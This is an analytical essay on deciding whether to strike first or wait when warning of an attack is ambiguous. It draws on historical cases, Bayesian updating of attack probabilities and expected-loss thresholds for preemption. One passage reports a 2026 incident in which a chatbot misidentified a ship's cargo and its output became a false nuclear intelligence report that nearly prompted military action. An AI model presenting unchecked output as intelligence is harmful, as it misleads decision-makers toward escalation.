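# Striking First or Waiting When Warning of an Attack Is Ambiguous

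## The choice between striking first and waiting

A government that sees signs of a coming attack must choose between striking first and waiting, which is hard when the signs also fit an innocent explanation. Striking first may blunt the attack or start a war that nobody had planned. Waiting may bring better information, but the enemy may attack in the meantime. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, traces most of the theory to historians of the July Crisis of 1914, the weeks of threats and mobilisation that led to the First World War, and to Cold War strategists, who worried that American bombers within easy reach of the Soviet Union invited a first strike. Intelligence officers began to treat warning as a discipline of its own after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, according to Proctor's *The Warning Renaissance* (2024). Governments face a version of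 the same choice when they worry about a rival's weapons programme or its progress in artificial intelligence rather than its army.

### State A and State B

Suppose State A's satellites show three divisions of State B's army moving toward the common border, with fuel and ammunition behind them. State B says it is holding an exercise, and it held a smaller one last autumn. State A's air force could hit the columns tonight, while they are bunched on the roads. In a few days they will have spread out and the chance will be gone.

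Egypt put Israel in much this position in 1973. It had held yearly exercises near the Suez Canal since the late 1960s, and Copple (2024) describes in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* how Israeli analysts grew used to the annual surge of troops. That autumn Egypt called up four divisions of reservists for the exercise, then announced the release of 20,000 of them. It attacked two days later, on 6 October. The Soviet Union likewise passed off its build-up against Czechoslovakia in 1968 as a "rear services exercise", according to the American warning analyst Cynthia Grabo in *Strategic Warning*. But Egypt's troops had gone home after the earlier exercises, so State A cannot assume that an exercise near its border is a cover for an attack.

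State A has strategic warning, which is notice before any attack that a rival may be preparing a hostile move. The warning is also ambiguous. The evidence fits both a coming attack and an innocent explanation, so State A's own analysts disagree about how probable an attack is. Practitioners use these words loosely. According to Copple, American planners call warning "ambiguous" once military preparations start to show and "unambiguous" in the last days before a war. But Copple also attended a planning session where officers argued for more than 90 minutes over what "unambiguous" meant and disagreed more at the end than at the start. Proctor finds so little agreement across the American intelligence agencies that he would retire the standard labels.

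### The four outcomes

State A can strike or wait, and State B either is or is not about to attack, so there are four possible outcomes. The losses below are invented and scaled so that the worst is 100.

| | State B is about to attack | State B is only exercising |
|---|---|---|
| **State A strikes first** | War, begun on State A's terms. Loss: 70 | A needless war (a false alarm). Loss: 70 |
| **State A waits** | War, begun by State B's blow (a miss). Loss: 100 | Nothing happens. Loss: 0 |

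The first-strike advantage is 30, the gap between the two figures in the left-hand column. It measures how much less the war harms the side that strikes first than the side that is struck. Even if its first strike works perfectly, State A is still at war. The advantage may be the difference between winning and losing, or, as RAND points out, it may only make the same war somewhat less damaging.

In the right-hand column the whole 70 is escalation cost, the loss that a state brings on itself by starting or widening a conflict. Besides soldiers and equipment, RAND counts the reaction of other governments, the attacker's reputation, politics at home and the leaders' moral scruples, all of which can be decisive. When Israel's leaders finally saw the Egyptian attack coming in October 1973, they chose not to preempt it, which RAND attributes to political drawbacks that outweighed a considerable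 military advantage. Giving both strikes the same loss is a simplification. Troops on exercise might hit back more slowly than troops about to invade, but foreign governments would also blame State A more for attacking them.

The action threshold is the probability of an enemy attack above which striking first has the smaller expected loss. It depends on how much a justified strike would help and how much a mistaken one would hurt. RAND correctly remarks that if the chance of an attack is 50-50, striking first is as likely to make things better as worse, but adds in a note that leaders also need to know how much worse an attack would be than the existing peace. In State A's case, a justified strike reduces the loss by 30 and a mistaken one increases it by 70, so at even odds striking first has the larger expected loss.

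The left-hand column, "about to attack", properly covers only attacks that will come whatever State A does short of striking. RAND argues that an attack is inevitable only if the rival is inclined to launch it and nothing diverts the rival before the day comes. State B's generals might have a real plan and orders to match, but its president might still call off the attack on seeing State A's defences manned. If State A struck in that case, it would start a needless war even though its spies had been right about the plan. Better intelligence can establish whether there is a plan, but not what State B's president will do if the president has not yet decided.

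### Preemption and prevention

Preemption means striking first because an attack is believed to be imminent, as when State A bombs the columns because it believes they will cross the border within days. Prevention means striking first to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no attack is believed to be imminent. State A might expect no attack this year, for example, but bomb State B's best divisions while they are lined up on a road because State B is arming quickly and State A fears what it will be able to do in five years. The aircraft and targets might be the same in both cases. RAND describes the preemptive motive as a wish to strike first rather than second, and the preventive motive as a wish to fight sooner rather than later. Its standard examples are Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 for preemption and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 for prevention.

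Official definitions of preemption tend to assume that the warning is clear. The US Defense Department's definition, quoted by RAND, requires "incontrovertible evidence" of an imminent attack, and the Royal Australian Air Force writes of an "obvious threat". State A has neither. RAND considers such definitions too narrow for analysis, which seems right, because a government that strikes because it thinks an attack next week is likely has a preemptive motive, whether or not a court would later accept the evidence.

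The distinction between preemption and prevention matters because it changes the risk of waiting. A state that fears an attack within days may lose its first-strike advantage in that time. A state that fears a shift in power usually has months or years, during which the rival's government may fall or its economy may stall, and it can often still preempt if the danger becomes imminent. The evidence also differs. State A's preemptive case rests on what State B intends now, while a preventive case rests on a forecast of what State B will be able to do and will want to do. Such forecasts are easily wrong. German leaders in 1914 thought Russia would soon be too strong to defeat, and RAND notes that they overestimated how fast the Russian economy was growing.

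International law accepts truly preemptive attacks as self-defence but usually rejects preventive ones, so a preventive strike tends to carry a greater risk of escalation. This gives governments a reason to call preventive attacks preemptive. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 used "preemption" for attacks on threats that were not yet imminent, and the US and British governments then applied the term to the invasion of Iraq. Some cases are hard to classify. Iraq's Osirak reactor was a distant danger to Israel in 1981, but Israel believed it would soon lose its chance to destroy the reactor, so it faced the kind of time pressure more typical of preemption.

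Preemptive wars are very rare. The political scientist Dan Reiter, whose count RAND reports, found three since 1815: the First World War, China's attack on United Nations forces in Korea and the 1967 war. By comparison, RAND lists eight wars since 1792 that a major power started to head off its own relative decline. Preemptive wars are rare partly because governments planning an attack try to hide it, which gives their victims little chance to strike first. Reiter's own explanation is that leaders know how dangerous the pressure to strike can be and use diplomacy to relieve it.

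### Between striking and doing nothing

If State A fears an attack, it has options besides bombing and doing nothing. These options differ a good deal in how fully State A can reverse them.

| Step | What State A gains | Can State A undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Collect more intelligence | A better estimate of what State B intends | Yes, except for the time spent |
| Raise the alert | Forces ready in hours instead of days | Yes, though crews tire if it lasts |
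| Disperse forces | Fewer easy targets for State B | Mostly, with some cost and disorder |
| Mobilise reserves | An army fit to fight | Slowly and expensively, and State B may have answered by then |
| Warn State B in public | Possible deterrence, and allies on notice | No |
| Talk to State B in private | A chance for State B to explain or back down | Mostly, but State B keeps what it learned |
| Strike | The first-strike advantage, if an attack was coming | No |

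RAND treats alerts, mobilisation and diplomacy as alternatives to attack. It considers them most useful when striking first would gain little but visible defences might still deter the rival or limit the damage. When Iraqi forces moved threateningly toward Kuwait in late 1994, the United States rushed troops to the Persian Gulf but did not attack. RAND suggests calling this "preemptive deterrence".

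Dispersal shows how such a step can change the original choice. If State A moves its aircraft off their main bases, State B's first strike destroys fewer of them. If State A's loss from being struck falls from 100 to 85, for example, its first-strike advantage drops from 30 to 15, which halves its military reason for attacking. But State B can disperse too, and once its columns spread out, State A's option to strike loses much of its value. For this reason, RAND allows that preemption sometimes means acting before the enemy disperses or mobilises, not merely before it attacks.

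A public warning is hard to take back. If State A accuses State B of planning an invasion and no invasion comes, foreign governments will discount State A's next accusation. The accusation may also have shown State B which source disclosed the plan. In the days before Pearl Harbor, Copple writes, the two senior American officers in Hawaii were under strict orders to share their war warning with as few people as possible, in order to protect its sources. A private message is less risky because either side can drop the subject without losing face.

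State A can send its reservists home within weeks, but it cannot reverse whatever State B decided when it saw them called up.

### Warning of an attack, and warning of its date

State A's president will want to know whether, when and where State B will attack. Analysts can often say something useful about whether it will. *Strategic Warning* (Davis, 2003), a paper from the CIA's school for analysts, divides such answers into tactical warning, which concerns specific threats and incidents, and strategic warning, which concerns dangers in broad terms.

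Grabo ranks the judgments by how far a government should trust them. Analysts have a good and sometimes excellent chance of telling whether an enemy is preparing to attack. They are less reliable on whether its preparations are complete, still less reliable on when they will be complete, and least reliable on when it will strike. Timing is hardest to judge because the most visible preparations, the large movements of troops and supplies, come weeks or months before the attack. In the last days there is sometimes a lull, and the remaining steps are small and easy to hide: staff meetings, the issue of ammunition, a night move to the start line, and the order to attack.

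The date may also change after the enemy has fixed it. Grabo cites a study of 162 operations with a planned day of attack, in which about 44 per cent ran late, 5 per cent went early and 51 per cent kept to schedule. Weather and administrative problems were the most common causes of delay. A spy who reports the planned date correctly may therefore still turn out to be wrong. Japan's experience in Manchuria in 1945 illustrates the gap between the two kinds of warning. Its officers watched Soviet forces gather for about seven months and judged correctly that they would attack and that they would be ready at any time after 1 August. The Japanese army there still had no immediate warning of the attack on the night of 8–9 August. Whether that was a success or a failure of warning is partly subjective, and Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues for grading such outcomes along a spectrum.

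Officials keep asking for the date of an attack because their own preparations depend on it. Israel's plan in 1973 assumed 48 hours of clear notice, the time it needed to call up reserves and move them to the front. A state cannot keep reservists from their jobs, or crews beside their aircraft, indefinitely because an attack will probably come. Readers also lose patience with undated warnings. In the autumn of 1969 American analysts forecast a North Vietnamese offensive in Laos every week for eight weeks, then dropped the forecast because readers had begun to question it, though the analysts still thought it was right. They renewed it in January, and the offensive came in mid-February. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia some policy officials complained that nobody had warned them more specifically, although in Grabo's view the intelligence they already had on the Soviet build-up was excellent.

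Even when a precise warning arrives, it may be of little use to leaders. Three hours' notice lets a commander man the guns, but, as Grabo points out, it hardly gives a government time to make a new decision and carry it out. Proctor argues that the purpose of warning is to give leaders that time, and that analysts should therefore consider what is possible, not only what is most probable. So State A has to choose among the steps in the table while it is still disputed when, and perhaps whether, an attack will come.

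## Judging how likely an attack is

To choose sensibly among these steps, State A's president needs at least a rough idea of how likely an attack is. Governments have often badly misjudged this. Scholars have argued about why for some sixty years and still disagree about who is to blame.

### Why governments miss attacks

Roberta Wohlstetter, an American historian who worked at RAND, wrote the founding study, *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). The United States had broken Japan's diplomatic code and expected a war, but the attack on Hawaii still surprised it. Wohlstetter argued that the useful clues, which she called signals, lay among a much larger mass of irrelevant or contradictory ones, which she called noise. The clues that pointed to Hawaii are easy to pick out once you know the bombers went there, but an officer reading the same messages in November 1941 had at least as much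 reason to worry about Malaya or the Philippines.

The last ten days before the attack on Pearl Harbor show how real and misleading signals were mixed. Copple recounts that on 27 November the US Navy warned its commanders of a possible Japanese move "in any direction", and its analysts in Hawaii thought Malaya was the most likely target. Three days later the Japanese navy changed its radio call signs. Its carriers then crossed the Pacific in radio silence while stations on shore sent false traffic. The US Navy found out that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes, and the Army was listening for coded orders in Japanese weather broadcasts, which produced nothing useful. Neither service told the other about this. At 7.02 on the morning of the attack, radar operators on Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, picked up a large group of aircraft. The lieutenant on duty took them for American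 bombers arriving from the mainland and told the operators to disregard them.

Ephraim Kam, an Israeli scholar and former intelligence officer, put more weight on the ideas that analysts bring to the evidence. In *Surprise Attack: The Victim's Perspective* (1988), he argued that they start from a fixed conception of what the enemy wants and can do, and interpret new reports to fit it. If he is right, collecting more reports may not help. Edwin Layton, the Pacific Fleet's intelligence officer, heard nothing from the Japanese carriers and assumed they were still in home waters, because carriers at sea had sounded different in the past. The usual example of such a conception is the one behind Israel's mistake about Egypt in 1973, and Copple finds another behind the Hamas attack of October 2023. Fourteen months before that attack, Israeli signals intelligence officers had a report of the plan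 but dismissed it as "aspirational" because they thought it was beyond Hamas's abilities.

The American political scientist Richard Betts blamed leaders more than analysts. In his article "Analysis, War, and Decision" (1978) and his book *Surprise Attack* (1982), he argued that some warning usually arrives, but leaders disbelieve it or respond too slowly. Stalin received many reports of the coming German invasion in 1941 and refused to act on them. Copple cites Douglas Borer, Stephen Twining and Randy Burkett, who similarly hold that American intelligence gave clear warning of the Korean War, the Tet Offensive and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Presidents and defence officials largely failed to recognise it because they were pursuing other policies.

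Grabo's advice is more practical. Her method starts with a list of indicators, which are observable steps, such as calling up reserves, that a rival is more likely to take if it is preparing an attack. Analysts draw up the list before any crisis, from the rival's military doctrine and past behaviour, and then watch for each step. But Grabo did not think they could judge how likely an attack is just by counting the steps they saw. They also have to judge what the rival intends, and a costly build-up that goes well beyond the needs of an exercise is itself evidence of intent. A list can also be based on the wrong kind of war, as in 1973, when Israeli analysts were watching for preparations that Egypt had decided to do without.

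Most of this work concerns attacks that succeeded. Erik Dahl, an American scholar and former naval intelligence officer, compared intelligence failures with successes in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013). He concluded that leaders act when the warning is specific and they are already receptive to it. Six months after Pearl Harbor, American codebreakers told Admiral Nimitz that the Japanese fleet would attack Midway and roughly when. Nimitz trusted them and had his carriers waiting. This is discouraging for State A because the exact date and place of an attack are the details its analysts are least likely to learn.

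These diagnoses call for different remedies. Sorting reports better would help against noise, and a team of official dissenters might lead analysts to question a fixed conception, but neither would have helped Stalin's generals much. More than one diagnosis can apply to the same failure, however. Copple borrows from Thomas Mahnken a sequence of four steps in which intelligence officers must observe the enemy's action, analysts must interpret it correctly, leaders must decide to respond, and they must choose the right response. If each step independently succeeded 80 per cent of the time, all four would succeed only about 41 per cent of the time. A historian can therefore usually find a failed step that fits any of these diagnoses, and Pearl Harbor supports several of them at once.

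Ikani's typology can help identify where a warning failed. It grades separately whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time, whether the warning reached the right people, and whether leaders were receptive to it. She applied it to 23 public records on three cases: Britain's warnings about Covid-19, American warnings of Russian interference in the 2016 election, and the European Union's warnings before Russia annexed Crimea. Performance within a single case often differed considerably across these dimensions. Ikani chose the cases to illustrate the typology, so they do not show whether Betts's diagnosis is right more often than Wohlstetter's.

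### Copple's case against waiting for certainty

Copple argues for plans that start on ambiguous warning and depend on how the rival has placed its forces and how ready they are. American intelligence agencies attach high, moderate or low confidence to their judgments, and "unambiguous" warning corresponds roughly to high confidence. Officials outside the agencies tend to take it to mean certainty, so they write plans that begin only once they are certain, which they may never be. In Copple's view, the two commanders in Hawaii had ample warning in December 1941 and could have acted, but waited for something clearer.

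Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 supports this. American and British intelligence warned their governments three months ahead. Russian units then moved toward the border from distant military districts, and on 19 February, days before the invasion, Russia set up field hospitals near it. Few warnings are better, but the invasion still caught France and Germany off guard because, Copple writes, they refused to believe that Putin was serious. Evidence this strong failed to convince two well-informed governments, so State A should not expect evidence that will convince everybody.

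Copple's argument is strongest for precautions that a government can reverse. Both main case studies, Pearl Harbor and 1973, are of attacks that happened. They show the harm waiting did in those years, but not how often equally alarming evidence came to nothing. State A needs to count both attacks and false alarms to work out the probability of an attack.

### Updating the probability

Suppose that of every 1,000 build-ups like State B's, 20 are real preparations for an attack and 980 are exercises. State A should then start by putting the chance of an attack at 2 per cent, which is called the prior. State A's analysts then learn that State B has called up reserves, which they believe happens in 90 per cent of real preparations and 15 per cent of exercises. These figures are invented.

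Of the 20 real preparations, 18 would include a call-up, as would 147 of the 980 exercises. State A is now looking at one of those 165 build-ups, so the chance that it is a real preparation is 18 in 165, or about 11 per cent. The calculation is shorter with odds. The prior odds of an attack are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A call-up is six times as common in real preparations as in exercises (90 per cent against 15 per cent), so the odds become 6 to 49, which is again about 11 per cent.

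Then a satellite photographs field hospitals near the border. Suppose that field hospitals, like the call-up, are six times as likely in real preparations as in exercises, and that in either case a call-up doesn't make them more likely. The odds of an attack rise by another factor of six, to 36 to 49, which is a probability of 42 per cent.

| Evidence | Real preparations | Exercises | Chance of an attack |
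|---|---|---|---|
| A build-up near the border | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Reserves called up as well | 18 | 147 | 11% |
| Field hospitals as well | about 16 | about 22 | 42% |

The probability of an attack stays low even after a sign that accompanies nine out of ten real attacks, because exercises are so much more common than attacks. Many people would guess a much higher figure.

The prior matters as much as a good piece of intelligence. An analyst who began at 10 per cent would reach 40 per cent on the call-up alone. A colleague who began at 2 per cent would need both the call-up and the field hospitals to reach about the same figure. They may argue for hours about the satellite photographs when they actually disagree about State B's character. If they write down their numbers, they can at least see where they differ.

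A missing indicator is also evidence. Suppose State A looked for a third sign of the same quality, such as ammunition trains, and found none. It should then multiply the odds of an attack by 10/85, because 10 per cent of real preparations lack that sign, compared with 85 per cent of exercises. This would lower the probability of an attack from 42 per cent back to 8 per cent. The full reduction is justified only if State A would have seen the trains if they were there.

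### Two reports from one source

Suppose that State A received the reports of the call-up and the field hospitals from the same agent. If he invented the first report, he could as easily have invented the second, and if he is repeating a rumour, both reports may come from it. If the second report adds no new evidence, the estimated chance of an attack stays at 11 per cent. If State A treated the two reports as independent, its estimate would be nearly four times too high.

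Evidence from two honest sources can also overlap, even when the sources are independent of each other. The agent reported a call-up and the satellite photographed field hospitals, but an exercise large enough to need reservists will often include medical units too. If 60 per cent of exercises with a call-up also had field hospitals, the photographs would multiply the odds of an attack by only 1.5, raising the chance from 11 to about 16 per cent.

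In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018) build this caution into a mathematical model of warning. They treat dependent sources as a single source. When a new report changes the analyst's opinion of a source, the analyst has to reweigh everything it reported before. They concede that this may be impossible if nobody can tell where a report came from.

An incident in the spring of 2026 shows how hard it can be to judge how likely an attack is. During the American war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the incident for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four unnamed sources. According to The Indian Express' summary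 of their account, *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot a mix of classified signals intelligence and public information, including details of the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as an intelligence report.

All four sources told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Gulf News' *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China* adds that two described armed personnel preparing to board, while two others said aircraft were already in the air. Officials stopped the operation after investigating the report that prompted it and finding that its author had used a chatbot. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product.

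There is little official evidence either way, and neither the US nor the Chinese government appears to have confirmed or denied the story. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, which had supplied the underlying intelligence, did not answer CNN's questions. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), US Central Command did not immediately reply to a request for comment. Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons have since asked for investigations by the inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of the defence and intelligence agencies. But their letter relies on public reports of the incident, and nothing they released independently confirms it, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. The Chinese response in Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for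 China-US cooperation* (2026) comes from academics interviewed by a state-run newspaper.

If CNN's sources are right, officers who received the report had what looked like intercepted communications, shipping documents and an analyst's assessment, all in agreement. The nuclear claim came only from the chatbot's identification of the cargo, and nobody knew how often it got such identifications wrong. Circulating the report within the military added no evidence. Both of Dahl's conditions for action were present, since the warning named a particular ship and commanders were ready to believe it. Those conditions explain why governments act on a warning, but a warning can meet both and still be false. In Ikani's terms, the warning was communicated well and leaders were receptive to it, which made the failure of analysis more dangerous. The Army and Navy had the opposite problem in 1941, because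 they had good information but did not share it widely enough.

### Where the 15 per cent comes from

State A can estimate how often a call-up precedes an attack by studying past attacks. To learn how often a call-up happens without an attack, it has to study exercises and crises that ended quietly, and few books cover those. Ikani observes that research on warning still focuses on isolated cases of failure, and even the successes Dahl studies mostly involve real attack plans.

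This bias makes indicators look more reliable than they are. Suppose State A's analysts based their 15 per cent on a handful of exercises they remembered, and a full count would have given 45 per cent. The call-up would then only double the odds of an attack. If the analysts had overrated the field hospitals by as much, the chance of an attack after both signs would be under 8 per cent, not the 42 per cent they calculated. Hindsight makes the problem worse, because a historian who works backwards from an attack will notice the clues that preceded it and overlook similar ones that no attack followed.

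When a predicted attack does not happen, it is sometimes unclear whether the warning was wrong. In 1994 the United States rushed troops to the Gulf and Iraq did not invade Kuwait. The warning may have been false, or the troops may have deterred an attack. A government that counts every such case as a false alarm will underrate its analysts, while one that counts every case as a success will not find out if they warn too readily.

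State B can change these figures deliberately. If it learns that State A watches for field hospitals, it can put them up in more of its exercises and hide them when it is preparing to attack. Suppose they then appear in 60 per cent of exercises and only 30 per cent of real preparations. Seeing them should now lower State A's estimate of the chance of an attack from 2 per cent to 1. If State A had not noticed the change, it would still multiply the odds by six when it saw hospitals, and it would feel safest when it saw none, even though their absence should now raise its estimate.

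Three divisions on the move are hard to hide, so a deceiver more often gives an innocent reason for the movement, as Egypt did with its yearly exercises before 1973. Copple argues that Egypt needed only enough contrary evidence to keep Israel from calling up its reserves in time, not complete surprise. State A therefore has to ask whether State B could have staged each reassuring sign, and how much doing so would hinder an attack. State B can announce that reservists are going home with almost no effect on its readiness, but sending them home while State A watches would delay an attack.

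Suspicion of this kind can go too far. If State A treats an exercise as proof of preparations and a cancelled exercise as proof of deception, it has the kind of fixed conception that Kam described, and no evidence could change its mind. One safeguard is for State A to write down in advance what it would expect to see if State B were not preparing to attack.

### The cry-wolf effect

People who hear several false alarms respond less to the next one, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. Judging by the figures above, State A will probably suffer from it even if its analysts are good. If they raise the alarm at every build-up that includes a call-up of reserves, they will do so 165 times in 1,000 build-ups and be wrong 147 times, or about eight false alarms for each real attack. The chance that the first eight alarms will all be false is roughly 40 per cent. A president who had heard eight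 false alarms in a row would probably stop listening, and might replace the analysts even though they had done nothing wrong.

If the analysts also waited to see field hospitals, they would raise the alarm about 38 times and be wrong about 22 times, which the president would tolerate much more easily. But they would miss nearly four of the 20 real attacks instead of two. Betts thought this was one reason intelligence failures are inevitable. A more sensitive warning system produces more false alarms, which then make people less sensitive to it. The American analysts who dropped their Laos forecast in 1969 had already let this effect change what they reported.

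Trusting a source less after false alarms is partly reasonable. If an agent has reported three invasions that never came, State A should give his fourth report less weight. But it should not count every alarm that no attack followed equally against the source. A correct warning will look false for a while if the enemy postpones its attack, as nearly half of the attackers in Grabo's sample did, and permanently if the enemy backs down.

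Giving leaders a number probably helps. If analysts tell the president that the chance of an attack is 11 per cent and no attack comes, that doesn't prove them wrong, and the president has no reason to feel deceived. If they say "an attack is coming" each time, they will quickly lose the president's trust. A number also makes it possible to check the analysts' record later, by counting how many of their 11 per cent warnings were followed by an attack.

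### When the analyst should raise the alarm

An analyst who has a probability must still decide whether to warn now or wait for more evidence. Blum and Paté-Cornell model this as a choice repeated every half-day. Each time, the analyst updates the probability that the crisis has reached each stage, then projects these probabilities forward to estimate how soon an attack could come. The analyst compares the expected losses from alerting now and alerting later, since an early alert wastes training and money and a late one leaves too little time to respond. If alerting now has the lowest expected loss, the analyst warns. Otherwise, the analyst waits for the next observation and repeats the calculation.

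Blum and Paté-Cornell try the model on Pearl Harbor, from the position of US Navy planners on 27 November 1941. The planners did not know where the Japanese carriers were, what their target was or how urgent their orders were. The model starts with the carriers in Japanese home waters, where American radio stations had last located them on 26 November. Blum and Paté-Cornell use documents from the time to estimate a 9.5 per cent chance that the target was Oahu and an 85.5 per cent chance that it was Manila Bay in the Philippines.

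After that, the planners' only evidence was radio silence. Blum and Paté-Cornell judge that silence was 80 per cent likely if the carriers were at home or far out in the open ocean, 50 per cent likely if they were close to one of their possible targets, and 20 per cent likely if they were around the Japanese-held islands to the south, where American officers expected a lot of radio traffic. So each silent half-day was slight evidence against an approach to Manila, which the carriers could have reached quickly, and for a long voyage toward Oahu. Silence was also consistent with the carriers never having left port. US naval intelligence settled on that explanation and gave too little thought to the others.

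In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, ten days of silence do not make an attack on Oahu look likely. The probability of one within the following week is too small to show up on the graph on 2 December, and is still only 2.5 per cent on 6 December. Yet the model recommends an alert on Oahu on 2 December, five days before the attack and with more than the two days they allow for a response. Such a small probability is enough to justify an alert because they set the cost of an alert at one hundred-thousandth of the cost of an unexpected strike on the fleet.

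The date of the model's alert deserves limited weight. Blum and Paté-Cornell found no record of how the American chiefs weighed these costs, and say that only their own sense of history justifies the figures. The result is sensitive to the cost they assigned to an unexpected strike, and the alert would have come later if they had thought the carriers more likely to pause on the way. They also knew that Japan had attacked Hawaii, which the Army's July 1941 list of likely Japanese objectives did not mention. Blum and Paté-Cornell added Oahu as a possible target because other documents warned that Japan might act "unpredictably". They admit that the model cannot show an analyst that a prior is wrong. It also needed some 14,000 probability estimates, though a computer could fill in most of them by rule.

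The model's assumption that an attack will come sooner or later matters more for State A. Under that assumption, an alert can be premature but never false. This was reasonable for the Pacific in late 1941, when American leaders thought war with Japan was inevitable, but State B's troops may finish their exercise and go home. The model therefore leaves out the worst result of a false alarm, a war that would not otherwise have happened.

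The exercise still supports Wohlstetter against the common view that a competent analyst would have seen the attack on Pearl Harbor coming. Given what American officers believed at the time, a careful analyst would have put its probability at a few per cent at most. But Copple is right that the commanders in Hawaii did not need to think an attack likely before taking simple precautions. They could have sent out more patrols at a probability of 1 per cent. State A can likewise raise its alert at 11 per cent, because it can stand its crews down again next week. But bombing the columns at 11 per cent would most likely start a war with an army that was only training.

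## How sure to be before striking first

After seeing the field hospitals, State A's analysts put the chance of an attack at 42 per cent. State A can use the losses in the four-outcome table to work out whether that is high enough to justify striking first.

### The action threshold

Let W be State A's loss if it waits and State B attacks. Let S be State A's loss if it strikes first when State B was going to attack, and E its loss if it strikes first when State B was not. If State A waits and State B does not attack, State A loses nothing. In the example, W is 100, and S and E are both 70.

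If the probability of an attack is p, waiting has an expected loss of pW. Striking has an expected loss of pS + (1 − p)E. Striking is better when the first figure is larger than the second, which rearranges to:

p > E / (E + W − S)

With State A's figures, the threshold is 70 / (70 + 30), or 70 per cent. At a 42 per cent probability of attack, the expected loss is 42 from waiting and 70 from striking, so State A should wait. In terms of odds, striking first has the lower expected loss only when the odds of an attack are higher than the ratio of E to the first-strike advantage, W − S. Here that ratio is 7 to 3.

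When a mistaken strike starts the same war as a justified one, E equals S and the threshold is S / W. Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, used this version in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He asked how likely an American nuclear attack would have to look before Soviet leaders preferred to strike first, and called that probability their "critical risk".

Suppose that, in this version, a first strike would cut State A's loss only from 100 to 95. A general could then truthfully tell the president that striking first is better than being struck first, but the president should still refuse unless the chance of an attack is above 95 per cent. RAND interprets the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in much this way. Attacking Soviet forces in Cuba looked so much worse than the existing peace that American leaders had good reason to try anything else that might work, even if it was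 unlikely to. RAND considers this a fundamental reason why preemptive attacks are so rare.

### What moves the threshold

Each row below changes one or more of State A's figures. In the last two rows, 100 stands for the loss from a nuclear attack.

| Situation | W | S | E | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A as described | 100 | 70 | 70 | 70% |
| State A has dispersed its aircraft | 85 | 70 | 70 | 82% |
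| State B's blow would be twice as bad | 200 | 70 | 70 | 35% |
| A justified strike would work better | 100 | 50 | 70 | 58% |
| Allies would desert State A after a mistaken strike | 100 | 70 | 120 | 80% |
| A small covert strike that State B might not answer | 100 | 85 | 10 | 40% |
| State B has nuclear weapons that a first strike would destroy | 100 | 20 | 20 | 20% |
| State B has nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike | 100 | 95 | 95 | 95% |

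Forces that can survive an attack raise the rival's threshold as well as State A's, because the rival gains less by striking first. Ellsberg was mainly concerned with the rival's threshold. He argued that if American bombers and missiles were easy to destroy, Soviet leaders might reasonably attack on the kind of ambiguous signs that any warning system occasionally produces. He recommended submarines, bombers kept in the air, and hardened or mobile missiles.

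His example of a bad purchase was a plan to put medium-range missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The Soviet Union could have destroyed most of them in a surprise attack, so they would have done little to deter one. But they would have made an American first strike much more effective. That would have given Soviet leaders more to lose by waiting and the United States more to gain by striking, so both thresholds would have fallen.

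Nuclear weapons can therefore raise or lower the threshold, depending on how many would survive a first strike. State A might strike on fairly weak evidence if it could destroy all of State B's missiles on the ground, but it would gain very little by striking first if even a few would survive to hit State A's cities.

The consequences of being the aggressor mostly affect E. According to RAND, a state that attacks first, even for defensive reasons, may find it harder to form alliances and may drive other states to combine against it. These consequences are milder if State A's allies have seen its intelligence and agree with it. They also tend to be milder for small or covert operations, which is why the covert strike in the table has a lower threshold than the full one, although it achieves only half as much. At 42 per cent, the covert strike would be slightly better than waiting, if State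 A were right that State B might not retaliate.

The formula and the law disagree in the third row. The formula allows State A to act on weaker evidence when it fears a more damaging attack. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 argued similarly that the case for acting early grows with the threat, even if the time and place of the attack remain uncertain. RAND reports that most legal scholars reject this. In their view, the size of the possible harm doesn't affect whether a first strike is legal, and the traditional test requires certain or nearly certain knowledge that an attack is imminent. A government that struck at 35 per cent might be following the formula correctly but would still face the full diplomatic consequences of an illegal war, which it should have included in E, and probably in S as well.

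Finally, the table puts the loss from peace at zero. Ellsberg pointed out that a government may come to expect losses even if it is not attacked, for example because it is losing a smaller war or faces an uprising at home. If State A expected to lose 20 in peace, a mistaken strike would make it only 50 worse off, and its threshold would fall from 70 per cent to 62.5 per cent. A government in serious trouble may therefore become more willing to strike even if it has no new evidence about its rival.

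### When the probability is only a range

State A's analysts may be unable to agree on 42 per cent. Suppose one puts the chance of an attack at 20 per cent and another at 80, and nobody can show either to be unreasonable. If the whole range lay below 70 per cent, waiting would be better whoever was right. *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a paper on decision theory, calls a choice "objectively rational" only if it does at least as well as the alternative at every probability in the range. With a range of 20 to 80 per cent, neither striking nor waiting meets that standard, so State A needs a further rule.

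| | Expected loss at 20% | Expected loss at 80% | Worst expected loss | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strike** | 70 | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| **Wait** | 20 | 80 | 80 | 10 |

The worst-case rule is to choose the option whose worst expected loss is smallest. State A would strike, since 70 is less than 80. The smallest-regret rule is to choose the option whose greatest regret is smallest, where regret is how much an option's expected loss exceeds that of the best option available. At 20 per cent, the expected loss from striking is 50 higher than from waiting. At 80 per cent, the expected loss from waiting is 10 higher than from striking. Under this rule State A would wait, because its greatest regret would be 10 instead of 50.

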